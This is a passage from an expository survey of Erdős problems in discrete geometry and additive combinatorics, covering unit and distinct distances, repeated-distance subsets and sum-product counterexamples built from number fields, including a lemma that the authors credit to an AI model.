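Tidor, Yu and Zakharov (2026), in *The Erdős distinct distances problem in $\mathbb{R}^3$*, list several problems for which mathematicians expected the integer lattice to be close to optimal. Szemerédi and Trotter proved that it is for incidences between points and lines, but it is not for unit distances in the plane. Constructions using number fields of growing degree have since beaten the lattice, or come close to doing so, in several related problems, though there are good reasons why they can't in others.

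### Many neighbours at one distance

Erdős also asked how large k can be if every point in a set of n points has at least k others at the same distance from it, where this distance may differ from point to point. Let f(n) be the largest such k. The grid gives f(n) > n^(c/log log n). Erdős conjectured that f(n) is at most n^(o(1)), and perhaps even n^(C/log log n).

Letting the distance vary from point to point matters even for eight points. Peter Fishburn found that f(8) = 4. If every point had to use the same distance, this would require 8 · 4/2 = 16 pairs at that distance, but u(8) is only 14.

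The conjecture is stronger than the near-linear form, so the counterexample refutes it too. Morrison points out that the average number of neighbours (points at distance 1) in the counterexample's sets is a fixed power of n. A bound for every point follows from starting with a set of n points that has at least n^(1+ε) unit-distance pairs and repeatedly deleting any point with fewer than n^ε remaining neighbours. Each deletion removes fewer than n^ε pairs, so deleting all n points would remove fewer than n^(1+ε) pairs, which means some points must survive. Each survivor has at least n^ε neighbours among the other survivors.

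Morrison credits the conjecture to a 1997 paper by Erdős and Falconer, which looks like a mistake for Erdős and Fishburn. Quaisser's review of *Equidistant points in the plane* shows that Erdős had already posed the question, with a prize, in 1994. According to Open-access mathematical research insights, he offered $500 for a proof and $100 for a counterexample, and later reduced the counterexample prize to $50.

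The best upper bound listed there is of order n^(4/11), weaker than the n^(1/3) neighbours per point that the 1984 bound allows for a single distance. Székely's argument gives a weaker bound here because more than two circles can pass through the same two points when the radii vary. Together, this upper bound and Naslund's lower bound put the exponent of f(n) between about 0.036 and 0.364.

### Subsets without repeated distances

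Lee, Pohoata and Zhu (2026), in *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances*, construct sets in which even small subsets must repeat a distance. For some fixed δ > 0 and every n, there is a set of n points in which every subset A of at least two points has some distance that occurs at least about |A|²/n^(1−δ) times. Here |A| is the number of points in A, and each pair counts twice.

Taking A = P gives another disproof of the unit distance conjecture. Smaller subsets settle two other questions:

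- If A contains no isosceles triangle, counting three equally spaced points on a line as one, each point has at most one neighbour at any given distance. No distance then occurs more than |A| times, so |A| is at most about n^(1−δ). Erdős had conjectured in 1980 that such sets P exist.
- If A has no repeated distance at all, |A| is at most about n^((1−δ)/2). Conlon, Fox and others had asked whether every set of n points contains a subset of this kind with n^(1/2−o(1)) points. The answer is no.

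The answers are different for points on a line. Any n such points contain a subset of n^(1−o(1)) points with no three equally spaced, and a subset of about √n points with no repeated distance.

The proof uses the same divisibility conditions as Tao's version of the counterexample. In the ordinary grid with the prime 5, the squared distance between two points is divisible by 5 if x + 2y has the same remainder modulo 5 at both points, or if x − 2y does. In any large subset of the grid, each condition holds for at least about a fifth of the pairs, so roughly two fifths of the squared distances are divisible by 5, instead of the one fifth we might expect. With k such primes, the excess is a factor of about 2^k, and in a field of degree d where all k primes split completely, it is about 2^(kd).

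This argument doesn't use the class group, but it needs enough split primes to outweigh a bound on the root discriminant that was fixed beforehand. Lee and colleagues therefore take their fields from the towers of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, which have infinitely many split primes. If the ramified primes are again 3 to 17, their estimates require 25 split primes.

### Sums and products

The sum-product conjecture has no distances in it. For a finite set A of numbers, let A + A be the set of all sums of two elements and AA the set of all products. The numbers from 1 to N have only 2N − 1 different sums, but N^(2−o(1)) different products. The powers 1, 2, 4, …, 2^(N−1) have only 2N − 1 products, but N(N + 1)/2 sums. Erdős conjectured in print in 1976 that no set can do well on both counts:

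max(|A + A|, |AA|) ≥ |A|^(2−o(1)).

Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, constructed arbitrarily large finite sets A of real numbers for which |A + A| and |AA| are both at most |A|^(2−c), for a positive constant c. They sketch a calculation that gives c = 0.00000087. The larger of A + A and AA must always have at least |A|^(4/3 + 10/4407 − o(1)) elements, so the true exponent is known even less precisely than for unit distances.

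Their set combines the two examples above. Take a number field of degree d whose embeddings are all real.

1. P consists of the integers of the field that are close to a large number X in every embedding. There are about X^d of them, up to a factor exponential in d.
2. G consists of the units whose absolute value lies between e^(−Y) and e^Y in every embedding. There are about Y^(d−1) of these, again up to an exponential factor.
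3. A consists of all products up, with u in G and p in P.

Every element of A is at most about Xe^Y in each embedding, so the sums all lie in a box not much larger than that, and |A + A| is at most (Ce^Y)^d · |A| for a constant C. The product of two units from G is a unit between e^(−2Y) and e^(2Y), and there are at most C^d · |G| of those, far fewer than |G|². So |AA| is smaller than |A|² by a factor of about |G|/C^d. If Y is a large enough constant, this factor is at least 2^d. We can then choose X so large that the factor (Ce^Y)^d in the bound on |A + A| is only a small power of |A|.

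The argument fails if many different pairs (u, p) give the same product. If u₁p₁ = u₂p₂, then u₁/u₂ is a unit close to 1 in absolute value in every embedding, and we need it to be 1. GPT-5.5 Pro suggested a short proof. If a unit u is not ±1 but has absolute value between 0.62 and 1.61 in every embedding, then u² + u^(−2) − 2 lies strictly between 0 and 1 in every embedding. The product of these values then also lies strictly between 0 and 1, but it must be an integer, a contradiction. According to Bloom and colleagues, this was the model's only main contribution to the final proof, although OpenAI's counterexample had prompted them to try number fields.

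The use of fixed windows in fields of growing degree and bounded root discriminant carries over from the unit distance problem. Since X and Y stay fixed, |A| and the saving are both exponential in d, so the saving is a fixed power of |A|. The argument doesn't use steps of absolute value 1, so the fields don't have to be CM fields. An earlier version of the proof used small split primes, and the four mathematicians were surprised to find these unnecessary.

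c is tiny because the window is large. In the numerical example, Y is 1,140,402 and X is about e^Y. Each increase of the degree by 1 multiplies the size of A by about e^1,140,406 but saves only a factor of e in the products, so c is about 1/1,140,406, or 0.00000088.

Fixing the degree and enlarging the window also fails here. For |A + A| to stay well below |A|², log |A| must be at least of order Y, so a saving of Y^(d−1) is only a power of log |A|. Lemley and Chew (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions*, proved that no choice of windows avoids this in a fixed field. If the product set is smaller than |A|² by a fixed power of |A|, the number of sums is asymptotically |A|²/2, which is about the maximum. The conjecture therefore remains open for whole numbers, which were Erdős's main interest.

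Erdős's conjecture for more than two terms fails by a much wider margin. He expected that, for any k, a set A would have either at least about |A|^k sums of k elements or at least about |A|^k products of k elements. Bloom and colleagues take A = G and get at most |A|^(C log k/log log k) sums and at most that many products. The exponent grows so slowly because adding k units from G enlarges the box only by a factor of k in each embedding.

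Related counterexamples exist in finite fields and in the p-adic numbers. *More sum-product type counterexamples* (Roche-Newton, Warren and Schildkraut, 2026) treats products with shifts and the set AA + A.

### Distinct distances

How few different distances can n points determine? A 10 by 10 grid has 4,950 pairs of points but only 50 distances. In a √n by √n grid, every squared distance is at most 2n and is a sum of two squares. Only a fraction of about 1/√(log n) of the whole numbers up to 2n are sums of two squares, so the grid has about n/√(log n) distances.

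A set with few distinct distances must repeat one of them often, so rescaling the set to make that distance 1 gives many unit distances. The converse fails because a set can repeat one distance very often and still have many distinct distances among its other pairs.

Guth and Katz proved that n points always determine at least about n/log n distinct distances, so the grid is within a factor of about √(log n) of the best possible. Their proof counts the quadruples p, p′, q, q′ in which the distance from p to p′ equals the distance from q to q′. For each quadruple with p and p′ distinct, exactly one rotation or translation of the plane takes p to q and p′ to q′. In suitable coordinates, the motions that take p to q form a line in space, so the quadruples correspond to intersections among n² lines. They showed that lines in space intersect much less often than lines in a plane if not too many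 of them lie on a common plane or doubly ruled surface.

The number of quadruples is at most about n³ log n, and it equals the sum of the squares of the number of times each distance occurs. A distance that occurs n^(4/3) times, the most the 1984 bound allows, adds only about n^(8/3) to this sum. The Guth–Katz theorem is therefore compatible with any exponent up to 4/3 for unit distances.

Their theorem leaves a gap of only √(log n), but number fields don't seem able to narrow it. In the collection by Alon and colleagues, Will Sawin considers a CM field K whose real subfield F has degree d. He takes as points all the integers of K of size at most R in every embedding. Their squared distances are integers of F between 0 and 4R² in every embedding. Up to a constant to the power d, the number of such integers exceeds the number of points by a factor of √(Δ_K/Δ_F), where Δ is the discriminant.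 With the bounds for the tower in the example with 101, this factor could be around a thousand for each unit of degree.

Only the fact that some of these integers can't be squared distances could make up for the loss. The prime 3 must divide a nonzero sum of two squares an even number of times. In the same way, a prime ideal of F that stays prime in K must divide a squared distance an even number of times. If the ideal has norm N, this condition reduces the number of possible squared distances by a factor of 1 + 1/N.

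Here an ideal of norm 103 gains less than 1 percent, whereas for unit distances each suitable prime ideal at least doubles the number of choices, whatever its norm. Even if all 78,498 primes up to a million split completely in F and their factors stayed prime in K, the combined gain would be a factor of about 15 per unit of degree. To make them all split, the simple Golod–Shafarevich test would require more than 500 ramified primes, and the resulting loss per unit of degree would be a number with over 400 digits.

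Using a tower with infinitely many split primes would not help either. Under the generalised Riemann hypothesis, at most about √X log X of the primes up to X can split completely in such a tower, so the product of the factors 1 + 1/p over all these primes stays bounded.

The integer lattice is also nearly optimal for minimizing the number of distinct distances in three dimensions. An N^(1/3) by N^(1/3) by N^(1/3) piece of the lattice has about N^(2/3) distinct distances. In August 2026 Tidor and colleagues proved that any N points in space determine at least N^(2/3−o(1)) distinct distances. The previous bound had an exponent of 3/5. Constructions from number fields therefore can't improve on the lattice by a fixed power of N for distinct distances in the plane or in space.

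### Unit distances in space

For unit distances in three-dimensional space, the integer lattice already gives a large exponent, 4/3. A ball of radius n^(1/3) contains about 4n points with whole-number coordinates, and the squared distances between them are whole numbers no larger than 4n^(2/3), so some distance must occur for at least about n^(4/3) pairs.

Choosing the distance carefully improves this only slightly. The number of ways to write m as a sum of three squares is √m times a bounded factor times the value at 1 of an L-function that depends on m. Arnold Walfisz showed that this value can be as large as a constant times log log m, so some distances occur for about n^(4/3) log log n pairs. Under the generalised Riemann hypothesis, the value can't grow faster. In the plane, choosing the distance carefully helps much more, because the best distances in the grid occur much more often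 than a typical one, which occurs only about n times.

Sawin tries the corresponding construction over a real field F of degree d, taking points whose three coordinates are integers of F. Ignoring factors exponential in d, there are n = R^(3d)/Δ_F^(3/2) points and R^(2d)/Δ_F^(1/2) squared distances. An average distance occurs n²·Δ_F^(1/2)/R^(2d) times, which equals n^(4/3)/√Δ_F. So the construction starts a factor of √Δ_F below the lattice's n^(4/3), and replacing x² + y² + z² with another quadratic form adds a loss from that form's discriminant.

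Only the L-function, a product over the prime ideals of F, can make up for this. An ideal of norm N contributes a factor of either 1/(1 − 1/N) or 1/(1 + 1/N), which is again very close to 1 unless N is small. Sawin considers this case worse than distinct distances, because some factors now reduce the count.

The upper and lower bounds in three-dimensional space are also far apart. In 2019, Joshua Zahl lowered the upper bound from order n^(3/2) to n^(295/197+ε) for every ε > 0, so the exponent is between 4/3 and about 1.4975.

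### Points in convex position

In 1959 Erdős and Leo Moser asked how many unit-distance pairs the n vertices of a convex polygon can have. They conjectured that the maximum is at most a constant times n. Herbert Edelsbrunner and Péter Hajnal found polygons with 2n − 7 pairs, a result cited in *On Isosceles Triangles and Related Problems in a Convex Polygon* (2010). Erdős and Fishburn later guessed that 2n is the right upper bound.

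Zoltán Füredi proved an upper bound of order n log n for convex polygons in 1990, so their growth exponent is 1 and no number field construction can change it. *Turán problems for Edge-ordered graphs* (2020) contains another proof and gives Aggarwal's bound of n log₂ n plus a constant times n, from *On Unit Distances in a Convex Polygon* (2010), as the best known. For a million points, this bound allows at least 20 unit-distance pairs per point, while the known examples have two.

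The counterexample's counting method also does not work for convex polygons. It relies on the same unit vector joining a great many pairs of points, but in a strictly convex polygon at most two pairs of corners can differ by a given vector or its negative. Such a polygon therefore needs at least half as many different unit vectors as it has unit distances.

For most norms, the unit distances among n points have at most 2n − 2 different directions, as Alon, Bucić and Sauermann explain in *Unit and distinct distances in typical norms* (2023). Each direction accounts for at most two pairs in a strictly convex n-gon, so the polygon has at most 4n − 4 unit distances. Nobody has proved a linear bound on the number of directions for Euclidean distance. Such a bound would prove Erdős and Moser's conjecture, which is still open. In March 2026, Open-access mathematical research insights' *Problem #96*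 still listed Aggarwal's n log₂ n + 4n as the best upper bound for the Euclidean problem.
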